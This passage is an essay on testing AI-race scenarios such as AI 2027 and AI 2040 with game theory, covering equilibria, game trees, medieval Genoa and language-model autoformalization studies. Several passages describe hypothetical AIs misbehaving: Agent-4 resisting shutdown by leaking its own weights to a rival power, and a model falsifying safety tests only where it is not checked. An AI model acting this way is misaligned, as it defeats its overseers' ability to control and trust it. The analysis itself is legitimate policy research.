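# Turning AI scenarios into games to test whether anyone would defect

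## Scenarios, games and profitable deviations

An AI scenario is a written story, with dates, of how AI development and the responses to it might unfold. The writer has to specify details that an abstract argument can leave open, such as which company leads, when a government steps in and how a rival responds. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations where the outcome depends on the choices of several parties. An analyst can use it to rewrite a scenario as a game, with explicit players, options, information and payoffs, and then check whether anyone in the story would do better by acting differently.

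The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has published two long scenarios. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027 while China steals one of its models and follows close behind. When signs appear that OpenBrain's newest system is working against its makers, a committee votes on whether to carry on. The scenario has an ending for each result. In one, the company carries on and AIs kill almost all humans in 2030, and in the other it slows down and humanity survives. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy and recommended neither course.

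Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out what they think governments should do in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to hold back, and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. In its announcement of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project (2026) described it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write both texts, wrote in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave believably and try to thwart America when they have reason to.

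Both texts turn on a choice between racing (developing AI as fast as possible) and restraint (deliberately going slower, called a "slowdown" or "pause" in the texts). Like every other story, both can describe what the actors do without showing what they could have gained by acting differently. A reader of a treaty scenario learns that two governments sign and comply, but may never learn what either could have gained by signing and then hiding a data centre. If that gain is large, the story is unstable because it depends on someone passing up an advantage for no stated reason.

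*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, says a common fault of policy proposals is that they assume actors won't follow their incentives. It suggests a question for finding this fault: "Is the world in equilibrium?" The world is in equilibrium, in this sense, if every actor has already taken the actions that serve it best, given what the others do and the constraints it faces. One way to check is a tabletop exercise, in which people play the roles and follow the interests of whoever they represent. About 25 of these exercises informed *AI 2027*. A formal game is a similar check done on paper, where a critic can see and dispute each option and payoff.

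### The parts of a game

*Game Theory* (Bonanno, 2015), a free university textbook, starts with a game from a British television show. The two players, Sarah and Steven, each secretly choose one of two strategies, "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that player gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything.

Whether Sarah should steal or split depends on what she wants. Stealing never brings her less money than splitting, so it is the rational choice if she cares only about her own winnings. But if she likes an even division best and, when she gets nothing herself, would rather Steven had the money than nobody, she should split regardless of what Steven does. The rules and prizes are the same in both cases, but Bonanno counts them as different games because a game includes the players' preferences.

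Payoffs express those preferences as numbers. If no chance is involved, only the order of the payoffs matters, so 4, 3 and 2 carry the same information as 100, 3 and −7. If chance is involved, the gaps between payoffs matter too, because a player may have to weigh a certain, middling outcome against a gamble between the best and the worst.

A payoff table has a row for each strategy of one player, a column for each strategy of the other, and both players' payoffs in every cell. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against what the others are doing. A profitable deviation is a change of strategy by one player that raises its own payoff while the others' strategies stay the same. A Nash equilibrium, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player has a profitable deviation. In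 symbols, if s* is the set of strategies and uᵢ is player i's payoff, then for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ open to that player,

uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ),

where s*₋ᵢ stands for the unchanged strategies of everybody else.

In one of Bonanno's several readings of this definition, which fits treaties closely, the players talk beforehand and reach an agreement that no court can enforce. The agreement is a Nash equilibrium if and only if no player who expects the others to comply has an incentive to break it.

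The formula uses "at least as great as" rather than "greater than", which makes the test weaker than it sounds. Suppose Sarah and Steven are both greedy, and she splits while he steals. Sarah gets nothing, but she would also get nothing by stealing, so she has no profitable deviation and the pair of choices is an equilibrium. A scenario can likewise pass a Nash check even if one of its actors is indifferent between keeping to its part and deviating. The definition also covers only deviations by one player at a time, so two players might still gain by changing course together.

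### Two standard games

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose once between restraint and racing, without first seeing the other's choice. In the first table, each cell lists A's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both countries restrain, each gets 3 but could get 4 by racing, so each has a profitable deviation. If only B races, B gets 4 and has no reason to switch, but A can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by racing as well. The same is true with the roles reversed if only A races. If both race, either country would fall from 2 to 1 by switching to restraint, so neither switches. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, although both countries prefer mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting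 whatever the other does.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change from the previous game is that mutual restraint is now worth 4 and racing against a restrained rival is worth 3, instead of the reverse. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium because a country that switches to racing falls from 4 to 3. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium because a country that switches to restraint falls from 2 to 1. The two mixed cells are not equilibria because either country would gain by switching. The restrained one would go from 1 to 2 by racing, and the racing one from 3 to 4 by showing restraint. The name stag hunt comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Some authors call the game a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

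Bonanno describes a quick way to find Nash equilibria in larger tables, which is to underline the row player's highest payoff in each column and the column player's highest payoff in each row. Any cell with both payoffs underlined is a Nash equilibrium.

In the stag hunt, a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability p, restraint gives A an average payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint has the higher payoff only when p is above one half. A government that would gladly keep a treaty may therefore race because it doubts that its rival will keep it. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassuring a country about its rival doesn't change its best choice, because racing has the higher payoff at every value of p.

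So whether a pause would hold can depend solely on whether a government would rather win alone or have both sides go slowly. A government that foresaw the deadly ending of *AI 2027* would be unlikely to rank winning alone first, but one that expected to control what it built might well do so. Calling the situation "an arms race" does not establish which payoff table applies.

### A path is not a strategy

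In most scenarios, each side reacts to the last move. A game tree, also known as the extensive form, shows this order, which a table hides. *Charting the Shapes of Stories with Game Theory* (Daskalakis, Gemp and colleagues, 2024) uses such trees to analyse fiction. Each tree starts from a single point, or node, at the beginning of the story. Players make choices at decision nodes, while chance nodes represent events decided by luck, such as whether a letter arrives in time. Each route through the tree, including the story as written, ends in an outcome with a payoff for every player.

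Players often do not know where in the tree they are. An information set is a group of nodes that a player cannot tell apart when it has to move. Romeo does not know whether Juliet is dead or drugged, so both possibilities belong to one information set and he must act the same way in either. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers see a system called Agent-3 fabricate results less often after honesty training, but they cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. If a game let them respond differently to an honest and a lying Agent-3, they would be acting on knowledge they lack in the story.

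A strategy specifies an action for every information set at which the player might have to move, including those on off-path branches, which nobody reaches if everyone acts as in the story. A path contains only the actions that somebody took. This difference can determine whether a player in the story would gain by deviating, as an episode from *AI 2027* illustrates.

In February 2027 China steals the weights of a model called Agent-2 (the numbers that make up the trained system), and the American president answers with cyberattacks on China's leading AI company. Treat this as a two-step game in which China steals or refrains, and America then attacks or holds back. America has four strategies, because it needs a plan for each of China's moves. Two of the four contain the attack that follows the theft in the story: attacking only after a theft, and attacking either way. In the scenario the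 attacks do no serious immediate damage, but suppose that they hurt, and give China these illustrative payoffs:

| China's payoff | America attacks only after a theft | America attacks either way |
|---|---|---|
| China steals | 1 | 1 |
| China refrains | 2 | 0 |

The events are the same across the top row, a theft and then an attack. In the left column, China has a profitable deviation because it would get 2 by leaving the weights alone. In the right column it has none, because it would be attacked anyway and might as well have the model. Whether the theft makes sense for China therefore depends on what America would have done if China had not stolen the weights, and readers can't learn that from a more detailed account of the theft.

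If America also prefers retaliating to letting a theft pass, the right-hand column gives a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is suspicious because it includes a plan by America to attack an innocent China. That situation never arises, so the plan doesn't lower America's payoff, and checking for a Nash equilibrium doesn't test whether America would carry it out. Subgame perfection is a stricter test that includes this check.

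### From story to check

The whole procedure has five steps.

1. List the players and the moves each one makes in the story. Events that nobody chooses, such as whether a safety technique works, become chance nodes.
2. At every decision, add the moves the player could have made instead, and follow each far enough to see how the others would respond.
3. Give every outcome a payoff for every player, including the outcomes on the new branches.
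4. Write down a full strategy for each player that produces the story, then change one player's strategy at a time and look for a higher payoff.
5. Change the doubtful assumptions, a few at a time, and run the test again.

It is easy to skimp on the second step, because an author who has spent months on one course of events stops noticing the alternatives. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model, Agent-4, is working against it and shuts it down. A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), follows a branch in which Agent-4 resists. Expecting trouble, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights, which gains it computing power and an ally abroad. *AI 2027* had left out this move, even though Agent-4 was the player with the most to lose.

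That variant is also a fair model for the fifth step. It makes two main changes: Agent-4 resists, and two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. It keeps the original dates to avoid confusing the analysis by altering too much at once. Even with two changes, it is somewhat unclear which one affected the outcome. Rerunning a game takes less effort than rewriting a story of several thousand words, so an analyst can make each change separately.

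Daskalakis and colleagues took *Romeo and Juliet* through much the same steps. They asked Google's Gemini, a language model, for the characters' options, their payoffs and the odds of chance events, including a roughly 30 percent chance that Juliet's message reaches Romeo in time. They then gave the resulting trees to a program that computes equilibria. In the smaller tree, Juliet fakes her death and Romeo, not knowing this, chooses to live, so Shakespeare's ending never happens. For the larger tree, they added the possibility that grief drives Juliet to kill herself. In that tree, she is as likely to marry Paris as to fake her death, and when she fakes it and the message fails, Romeo kills himself. In their terms, the larger game "rationalizes" the play, meaning that it has an equilibrium in which the events of the story occur with positive probability.

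The plot was the same both times, but adding to the game tree reversed the result. Whether a story passes or fails therefore depends on the particular game used to represent it. The smaller game's failure is also not conclusive, because the program reports one equilibrium for each tree and a tree can have others.

### Possible, stable, likely

People who call a scenario "realistic" may mean any of three things, and a Nash check directly tests only one of them. The most basic is that the path is possible, meaning that the players have the moves, knowledge and technology the story needs. While drafting *AI 2040*, the authors wanted America and China to agree on a pause before either had built an AI better than the best human programmers. They then noticed that a robust agreement would need ways of verifying compliance, and much of the technology for this did not yet exist. This was a problem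 of feasibility rather than incentives, and they fixed it by adding a crash programme for verification earlier in the story.

A path can be possible without being an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, both countries could show restraint, but each would then gain by defecting.

An equilibrium, in turn, may not be likely. The stag hunt has two equilibria, and the definition gives no reason to expect one over the other. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that the *AI 2040* team puts the odds of its own Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (Friedman) cites 3 to 15 percent from individual authors, along with the team's estimate of roughly 48 percent that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The team still considers the plan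 plausible enough to aim for, so its low probability doesn't prove a flaw in the incentives.

Adding detail makes a scenario less likely, even when every step is reasonable. Ten independent steps that are each 90 percent likely all come true only about 35 percent of the time. Readers tend to find a detailed scenario more likely, because events that are easy to picture seem more probable, an effect psychologists call the simulation heuristic. An author can't fix this by choosing the most likely event at each point. Eli Lifland, a co-author of both scenarios, explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, that if something wild has a 3 percent chance of happening each month and the author always writes that it doesn't, the story ends up too calm. Over two years, such an event is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once.

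Real actors also miss profitable deviations because they fail to coordinate, lack information or never think of the option. The AI Futures Project accepts any of these as grounds for a world out of equilibrium, provided the author makes the reason explicit. For example, a scenario can include a government that keeps a treaty because its intelligence service wrongly believes cheating would be detected. But the game then has to include that mistaken belief, and the analyst has to ask how long it would last.

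## From a story to players, moves and information

Historians and political scientists were turning stories into games well before anyone wrote AI scenarios. *Analytic Narratives* (1998), a book by Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast, gave the method its name. Each author took a historical puzzle, such as why the United States held together for decades before its civil war, and explained it with a narrative and a model, often a game. The social theorist Jon Elster thought the project too ambitious. According to Mongin (2018), a survey also titled *Analytic Narratives*, similar work developed separately in military and security studies, including several analyses of the Cuban missile crisis.

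### The method in three steps

Levi and Weingast (2022), in *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies*, break the model-building into three steps.

1. Extract from the narrative the key actors, their goals, the options open to each at a given moment, and the rules that in practice govern them.
2. Work out how their choices interact, and find an equilibrium.
3. Ask how the equilibrium would shift if some outside condition changed, and check that prediction against evidence. Economists call this comparative statics.

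They emphasize the third step most. Many case studies that contain a model, including several of their own, stop after the second step, and they do not count these as analytic narratives.

Their reason is that a single case usually fits more than one explanation. Suppose a country keeps a large, expensive army and its neighbour never attacks. The army may have deterred the neighbour, or the neighbour may never have wanted to attack, in which case the army was a waste of money. The two accounts differ only on an off-path branch, where the country has no army, and choosing between them requires evidence about what the neighbour wanted and believed. A treaty scenario with costly inspections and no cheating has the same ambiguity. Historians can use archives to resolve it. Someone writing a scenario set in 2029 has no archive but can state what each side would have done without the inspectors.

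The method suits only stories in which each actor's best choice depends on what the others do, and in which there are few enough actors to fit in a model. Levi's own study of conscription in the 1998 book uses the logic of a game without writing one down.

### Medieval Genoa as a game

Greif (2006), in *Building a State*, gives the full version of the book's best-known case. From 1099 to 1154 elected consuls governed the Italian port of Genoa in peace, but the city won few trading privileges abroad (ports, lower customs duties, legal rights), while its smaller neighbour Pisa won many. After 1154 Genoa suddenly acquired privileges around the Mediterranean. Ten years later civil war broke out. Lasting order came only after 1194, when the city began bringing in an outsider, the podestà, to govern it, usually for a year at a time. The same two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, were central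 to its politics throughout. Why did the clans keep the peace, then fight, then keep the peace again?

Greif's first game has two players, the clans. He treats each as a single actor for simplicity, although a clan contained several families and its members sometimes quarrelled. In 1144, for example, one member of the Embriaco family, which belonged to the Maneciano clan, had to swear to stop hostile acts against another. The ordinary citizens who elected the consuls are not players, and neither is the German emperor, who enters the game only as a risk of war for whichever clan rules the city.

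In each period, both clans decide simultaneously whether to join forces in piracy. Each then decides in turn how much of its income to spend on soldiers and whether to attack the other. Each can see how strong the other is. A clan that wins a civil war takes all future income from the privileges but gives up the profits of joint piracy.

In the equilibrium that Greif uses for the peaceful years, each clan keeps enough soldiers to deter the other. Every new privilege makes control of the city more valuable, so both clans need more soldiers to stay safe. As a result, both lose interest in new privileges before Genoa has the number that would make it richest.

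That explains the slow start, and it also yields predictions of the kind needed for the third step. A threat from outside makes ruling Genoa alone less attractive, so the clans should be able to acquire more privileges without fighting over them. In 1154 the emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps with an army. Members of both clans then served together as consuls for the first time in 49 years, and the clans acquired more privileges. When the threat receded in 1164, control of Genoa was worth more than ever, and the clans went to war. Pisa fits too, because a single clan dominated it and had no rival to deter.

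Greif adds the podestà as a third player for the years after 1194 and draws a small game tree. One clan decides whether to challenge the other, the second clan decides whether to fight back, and the podestà then chooses a side or stays out.

| Clan 1 | Clan 2 | Podestà | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace | No move | No move | Clans keep their incomes, podestà earns his wage |
| Challenges | Gives in | Stands aside | Clan 1 rules |
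| Challenges | Gives in | Joins clan 1 | Clan 1 rules and rewards him |
| Challenges | Gives in | Resists | Podestà fights clan 1 alone for control |
| Challenges | Fights | Stands aside | The clans fight for control |
| Challenges | Fights | Joins clan 1 | Clan 1 rules and rewards him |
| Challenges | Fights | Resists | Clan 2 and podestà fight clan 1 together |

In a peaceful year in Genoa, we see only the top row happen, but the other six rows explain why the peace holds. In Greif's equilibrium, clan 1 keeps the peace because clan 2 would fight if attacked, and clan 2 would fight because the podestà would then join it against clan 1. If clan 2 gave in instead, the podestà would take a reward from clan 1, provided clan 1 had one worth offering.

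The podestà's part in this depends on a comparison. Let p be the chance that clan 1 beats the other two together, W the podestà's wage, c the cost of fighting, and B the largest reward he could count on from clan 1. He resists if

(1 − p)W − c ≥ B.

B is what clan 1 would pay him once in power, which is only enough to stop him turning on it, whatever it had promised. If q is his chance of beating clan 1 alone and V is what ruling Genoa would be worth to him, then B is qV − c, or zero if that is negative.

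Small changes in p and q can decide whether the peace holds. In an invented example, W is 10, c is 2 and V is 30. A weak podestà, with p at 0.3 and q at 0.2, gets 5 from resisting and 4 from joining clan 1, so he resists. A stronger one, with p at 0.2 and q at 0.3, gets 6 from resisting and 7 from joining, so he joins and the peace breaks. He gains more from joining because he can extract a larger reward from the clan he helps. But the podestà cannot be too weak either, or he and clan 2 together would not deter clan 1.

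Genoa seems to have designed its rules with this in mind. The city paid the podestà well and kept his force small. It also barred him from marrying, buying property or doing business there, since a clan might have used any of these as another way to reward him.

Mongin reports that critics object to Greif's choice of players, saying the institution began with a decision by the German emperor, not the Genoese. In Greif's account, the emperor's agent did propose the first podestà, but when that man died in office, the Genoese picked his successor without asking. A game tree with only the clans and the podestà can explain why the arrangement lasted but not who started it, because the emperor has no move.

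### Who counts as a player

An AI scenario poses the same problem of choosing which players to include in the game tree. In an invented example, countries A and B have a treaty that limits the size of the AI systems they train. In March 2029 Corvid, a company in A, finds a way to train a far stronger system and asks its government for an exemption. The government refuses, Corvid drops the plan, and B stays in the treaty.

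The simplest tree has two players. A chooses between racing and restraint, and B then stays or leaves. This tree omits Corvid's request and the government's refusal because it treats the company and the government as one player. Splitting A into a government and a company adds three decisions: whether Corvid asks, whether the government agrees, and whether Corvid obeys. The scene assumes that Corvid obeys, but a company that expects a competitor to find the same method within months might do better by training in secret. An analyst using the two-player tree would miss that possibility.

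*Analytic Narratives* (1998) splits or merges actors depending on what each chapter explains. In Mongin's summary, Levi divided the state into an army, a government and a legislature, because she was asking why conscription laws changed and the three wanted different things. Rosenthal merged the parliaments and provincial estates of France and England into one "elite" facing the king, because he was asking who paid for wars. A reasonable rule for AI scenarios is to split a group when its members want different things and one of them could act on its own.

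By that rule, a leader is sometimes a separate player from the state. Suppose A's president wants to sign a treaty before an election but will have left office when the treaty comes under strain. The game tree then needs a chance node for the election and a second player, the successor, who decides whether to honour the treaty. Modelling country A as a single player assumes that the person who signs the treaty is also the one who has to comply with it.

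AI systems are the hardest case to classify as either players or chance nodes. Suppose Corvid's current system runs the company's safety tests and has a 10 percent chance of falsifying each result. If this is a chance node, like a faulty instrument, checking half the tests at random catches half the false results. If the system is a player that aims to get false results through and can tell which tests Corvid checks, it will falsify only the others, and the checks will catch nothing. The right classification depends on evidence about the system, especially whether it pursues an aim across tasks and whether it behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching. If that evidence is unclear, the analyst can build both trees.

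If each player makes one yes-or-no decision, every added player doubles the number of outcomes, so three players produce 8 and ten produce 1,024. Each outcome needs a payoff for every player, which means the ten-player tree needs 10,240 payoffs, more than any reader will check.

### Which options to include

B does nothing in the scene except stay in the treaty. Suppose staying is worth 3 to B and leaving openly is worth 2, because A would then race too. With those two options, B stays and the story looks stable.

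Now suppose B can train a large system in secret, which is worth 4 if nobody notices and 1 if A's inspectors find out. If B has a 60 percent chance of escaping notice, cheating is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 on average, and B still stays. At 70 percent it is worth 3.1, and B cheats. The outcome now depends on how good A's inspectors are, which the first tree left out.

Cheating secretly and leaving the treaty are separate options for B, even though both end its restraint, because they give A different moves. If the treaty requires 90 days' notice, A has three months to respond when B announces that it is leaving, but if B cheats, A has no reason to respond until it discovers the cheating.

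Delay is easy to miss because stories seldom mention periods of waiting. Corvid could wait a month before asking for its exemption and might learn in the meantime whether a competitor has the same method. The tree then needs a second point at which Corvid makes the same decision with more information. Sabotage removes other players' options. If B can disable Corvid's data centre, Corvid may no longer be able to train its system in secret by the time it wants to.

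Even whether to treat something as an option can matter. Mongin points out that Greif has two versions of his game for the consuls' period. The number of Genoa's overseas possessions is fixed in the simpler version, while the clans choose it in the other. Only the second version can show the clans weighing a civil war for control of the city against working together to gain more possessions.

A game tree can't include everything a government might do, so the analyst has to choose which options to keep. It makes sense to keep an option if the player could carry it out in the world of the story and somebody might want to. An option can matter even if nobody ever uses it. Neither of Genoa's main clans attacked the other between 1099 and 1154, but the possibility of an attack affected how much they spent on soldiers and how many privileges they sought. Tabletop exercises are a good source of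 missing options because the participants are looking for ways to win and aren't attached to the author's plot.

### Who moves first, and who knows it

When the payoffs allow more than one outcome, the order of moves can determine which one occurs. In the stag hunt, where both countries choose at once, each may race out of fear that the other will. If the payoffs stay the same but A moves first and B sees the move, B does best by matching it, since B gets 4 rather than 3 by answering restraint with restraint, and 2 rather than 1 by answering racing with racing. A therefore no longer has to fear that B will race if A holds back, and it chooses restraint for a payoff of 4 rather than 2.

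In the prisoner's dilemma it achieves nothing. B races whatever it sees A do, and A, knowing this, races too.

The order of moves depends more on what players know than on when they act. If A decides on Monday and B on Thursday, but B learns of A's decision only on Friday, B cannot respond to it. B's two decision nodes, one after each choice by A, then belong to a single information set, and the game is the same as if both had chosen at once. This is easy to get wrong when a scenario is dated, because each entry seems to follow from the one before.

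A player may also see another player's move with some chance of error, and even a small chance can have a large effect, as a game devised by the economist Kyle Bagwell shows. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) uses this game as a test case and gives only the ranking of its payoffs. The labels and numbers here are illustrative but keep that ranking, with the leader's payoff first.

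| | Follower yields | Follower competes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds back | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

A follower that sees the leader's move perfectly will yield if the leader expands, and compete if the leader holds back. The leader therefore expands and gets 5 rather than 4.

Suppose instead that the follower misreads the move 1 percent of the time. If the leader is sure to expand, a follower that seems to see it holding back should conclude that it has misread the move, and yield anyway. But if the follower always yields, the leader does better by holding back, which is worth 6, so expanding for certain can no longer be part of an equilibrium. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium left is the one in which the leader holds back and the follower competes, and the leader gets 4. The same error doesn't always change the result, though: in the stag hunt,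 mutual restraint survives it. Still, a scenario in which one side makes a visible first move and expects the other to respond should state how accurately the other side can observe that move.

The Corvid scene has a gap of this kind. The reader knows that Corvid dropped its plan, but B may not. If B's inspectors can tell, B has two decisions and four strategies, one of which is to stay if Corvid stopped and leave if it went ahead. Without inspectors, B has only two strategies, staying or leaving whatever Corvid did. Because a narrator sees everything, an analyst has to write down, for each decision, what the player had seen by then. Greif could reasonably assume that Genoa's clans knew each other's strength, since they were building fortified towers in the same city. A similar assumption about training runs inside data centres is much harder to defend.

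### Where chance comes in

The position of a chance node in the tree matters as well as its odds. Suppose Corvid's method has an even chance of working. If Corvid finds out before it asks for an exemption, and asks only if the method works, then the government and any foreign spy who hears of the request can infer that it works. If Corvid has to ask before it can test the method, they can't learn from the request whether it works. The events are the same in both versions, but B has a reason to react to the request only in the first.

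Writers can also present a choice as an accident. A scenario may say only that a model's weights leaked, even though someone let them leak, as Agent-4 does in the later variant of *AI 2027*. A chance node with a fixed probability, such as 5 percent, would make the leak equally likely whoever benefits, but a deliberate leak happens when it suits the person or system responsible.

Greif made the opposite simplification with the emperor, who plainly made choices but appears in the model as a probability of war. That probability falls as the ruling clan's army grows, so the emperor still responds to strength, but he cannot bargain, bluff or support one clan against the other. Greif defends this by arguing that the clans stood united against him, and cites the Genoese annals for 1155, when the consuls refused to pay Barbarossa and he left the city alone. An analyst who turns a rival government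 into a chance node needs a comparable argument, which would be difficult to make if that government is likely to offer a side deal.

### Using language models for the translation

Drawing game trees by hand is slow, and several groups have tried using language models to do it. The models are usually asked to produce trees for Gambit, a free software package that stores game trees and computes their equilibria. Daskalakis and colleagues used Gambit for *Romeo and Juliet*.

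Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024), in *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, assembled 110 descriptions of five classic two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Ten were textbook versions. For the other hundred, OpenAI's GPT-4o had rewritten the games as situations from business, politics, warfare and social life. Only half of the 110 descriptions gave payoffs as numbers. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to turn each description into a logic program, with a worked prisoner's dilemma as its example.

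On the first attempt, 108 of the 110 programs had no code errors. After dropping incomplete or ambiguous descriptions, Mensfelt and colleagues checked by hand whether 105 programs represented the described games correctly, and 88 percent did. The programs were correct for all the textbook versions, 90 percent of the new situations with numbers and 83 percent of those without. Most of the errors were wrong payoffs. Without a worked example, the model failed even on the standard prisoner's dilemma, writing a program that let a suspect move twice.

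These games have little or no sequence of moves. Deng and colleagues tried harder games, using 18 descriptions that include a simplified poker, a bargaining game and a nuclear crisis, and asked for a complete Gambit tree for each. Hidden information caused most of the trouble. When they asked GPT-4o for the tree directly and let it correct its code from error messages, it failed all five tries on 9 of the 11 games with hidden information.

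They therefore split the task in two. In the first stage, the model works out only which decision nodes a player cannot tell apart. In the second, it uses that answer to build the whole tree, again with error messages to help it fix its code. With both stages, GPT-4o got all 18 games right at least once in five runs, but only 11 of them right every time. It got the nuclear crisis, in which two countries choose between retreating and detonating without seeing each other's choice, right in two of the five runs.

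GPT-4o is now an old model, so these scores are out of date. In November 2026, in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues published results for five newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Each model formalised nine games with known rules three times, for a total of 135 attempts. All but one attempt produced a game that ran and was internally consistent. Only 28 had exactly the same structure as the researchers' own version, and the main error was adding structure that version didn't have.

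GPT-5.6 Sol matched exactly in 8 of its 27 attempts and Claude Opus 5 in only 1. By the study's measure, about a seventh of the structure that Claude Opus 5 produced had a basis in the researchers' versions. Some of the mismatched games may still be usable, because the comparison can mark a game down for splitting one state into two even if nothing of substance changes. The researchers also ran this test with the models' reasoning switched off, which probably lowered the scores. Still, the typical failure has changed since 2024, when GPT-4o produced wrong payoffs and confused information sets. The newer models produce games that run but contain things nobody asked for, and these additions are harder to notice because no error message appears.

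Djaffal and colleagues also tried open-ended situations, such as decisions over scarce resources, that could reasonably be formalized in several ways. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 produced a working game every time, and the other three models did so in about six attempts out of ten. It is still unclear whether the games were faithful, because the researchers had not yet had people judge them.

In a third set, they gave the models the same scenarios with and without the country's name, and for most models the name changed the structure of the game. They generated only one game per version, at a setting that allows random variation, so part of the difference may be noise. An analyst working on a scenario about America and China could run the text a few times with the real names and a few times with "country A" and "country B", then check whether the game trees differ.

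There is a larger gap between most of these tests and checking a scenario. The first two studies, and the nine games in the third, start from text that already describes a game. In one of Deng and colleagues' descriptions, a colony can accept its ruler's taxes or rebel. The description lists what the ruler can do in each case, gives the colony a 0.3 chance of winning a war, and states what nearly every outcome is worth to both sides. The model only has to transcribe this. In a scenario, the colony simply pays its taxes. Rebellion isn't listed as an option, the war has no stated odds, and there is no agreed game tree to check the model's answer against.

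Daskalakis and colleagues faced this problem with Shakespeare and had their model invent the missing choices. A language model is probably most useful in a similar role for an AI scenario, proposing options that the author overlooked. Because language models tend to add structure, a person then has to remove the options that the players could not carry out or would have no reason to want.

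## Setting payoffs without fitting them to the story

Once the game tree is complete, the analyst has to decide what each outcome is worth to each player. Someone who writes a treaty scenario usually wants the treaty to hold, and can unintentionally choose payoffs that make it hold. Few readers will dispute a payoff of 3 that should have been 2 for an outcome in 2031.

### What a payoff has to include

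Payoffs should be attached to outcomes rather than actions. In *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, a chapter of a book edited by Lake and Powell, Frieden (1999) distinguishes an actor's preferences, which rank outcomes, from its strategy, which is how it tries to get the best outcome it can. In one of his examples, a firm asks for a tariff and its government grants one. The firm would have preferred an import quota, and the government would have preferred to give no protection, so neither one's behaviour shows what it wanted most.

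Giving a government a high payoff for "racing" is the same mistake. One government may race because it wants to dominate its rival, and another because it fears that its rival will dominate it. Only the fearful one would stop if it could be sure the rival had stopped. The modeler therefore has to assign payoffs to every outcome a race might lead to, including domination and subjection.

Payoffs have to cover the whole outcome. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Within a round, each gets 2 if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe. If only one is unsafe, it gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. On these per-round payoffs alone, both players prefer mutual unsafe play to mutual safe play, so they have nothing to gain from a treaty. Game theorists call this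 ranking Deadlock.

But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, including the prize for winning, two players who always play safe get 59 each, while two who always play unsafe get 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the risk each has built up. If p is above 9/68, or about 13 percent, both would have done better by playing safe, a dilemma that the payoffs from a single round don't show.

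### When a ranking is enough

If a game has no chance events, the equilibria in which no player randomizes depend only on how each player ranks the outcomes, as *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) notes.

The Nash check doesn't even use the whole ranking, because it only compares a player's payoffs while the rival's strategy stays the same. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a country facing a restrained rival gets 3 for restraint and 4 for racing. If we subtract 1.5 from both numbers, for both countries, racing is still better by 1 and mutual racing is still the only equilibrium. But mutual restraint is now worth 1.5, less than the 2 from mutual racing, so the game has become Deadlock. A story in which both sides race passes the check in both games, so passing doesn't show whether the two governments are trapped in the race or prefer it to mutual restraint.

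When outcomes are uncertain, the size of the differences between payoffs matters. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which America could build superintelligence with a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. If America holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China builds it, in which case America either falls under China's power or suffers from China's loss of control. An American government that considers all three outcomes equally bad will build, because 10 percent is less than 20.

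Now suppose that China would keep control of its system, and that America thinks extinction is worse than subjection. Whether America should hold back depends on how much worse it thinks extinction is. If we ignore any benefit from winning, America should hold back only if extinction is more than twice as bad as subjection.

Size can matter even in a game without chance nodes, because the players may be unsure of each other. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They give each country 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint against a racing rival. (Their table fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first. Read in the usual order, restraint would be better whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.) If a country thinks its rival will show restraint with probability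 p, restraint is better when

10p > 2p + (1 − p),

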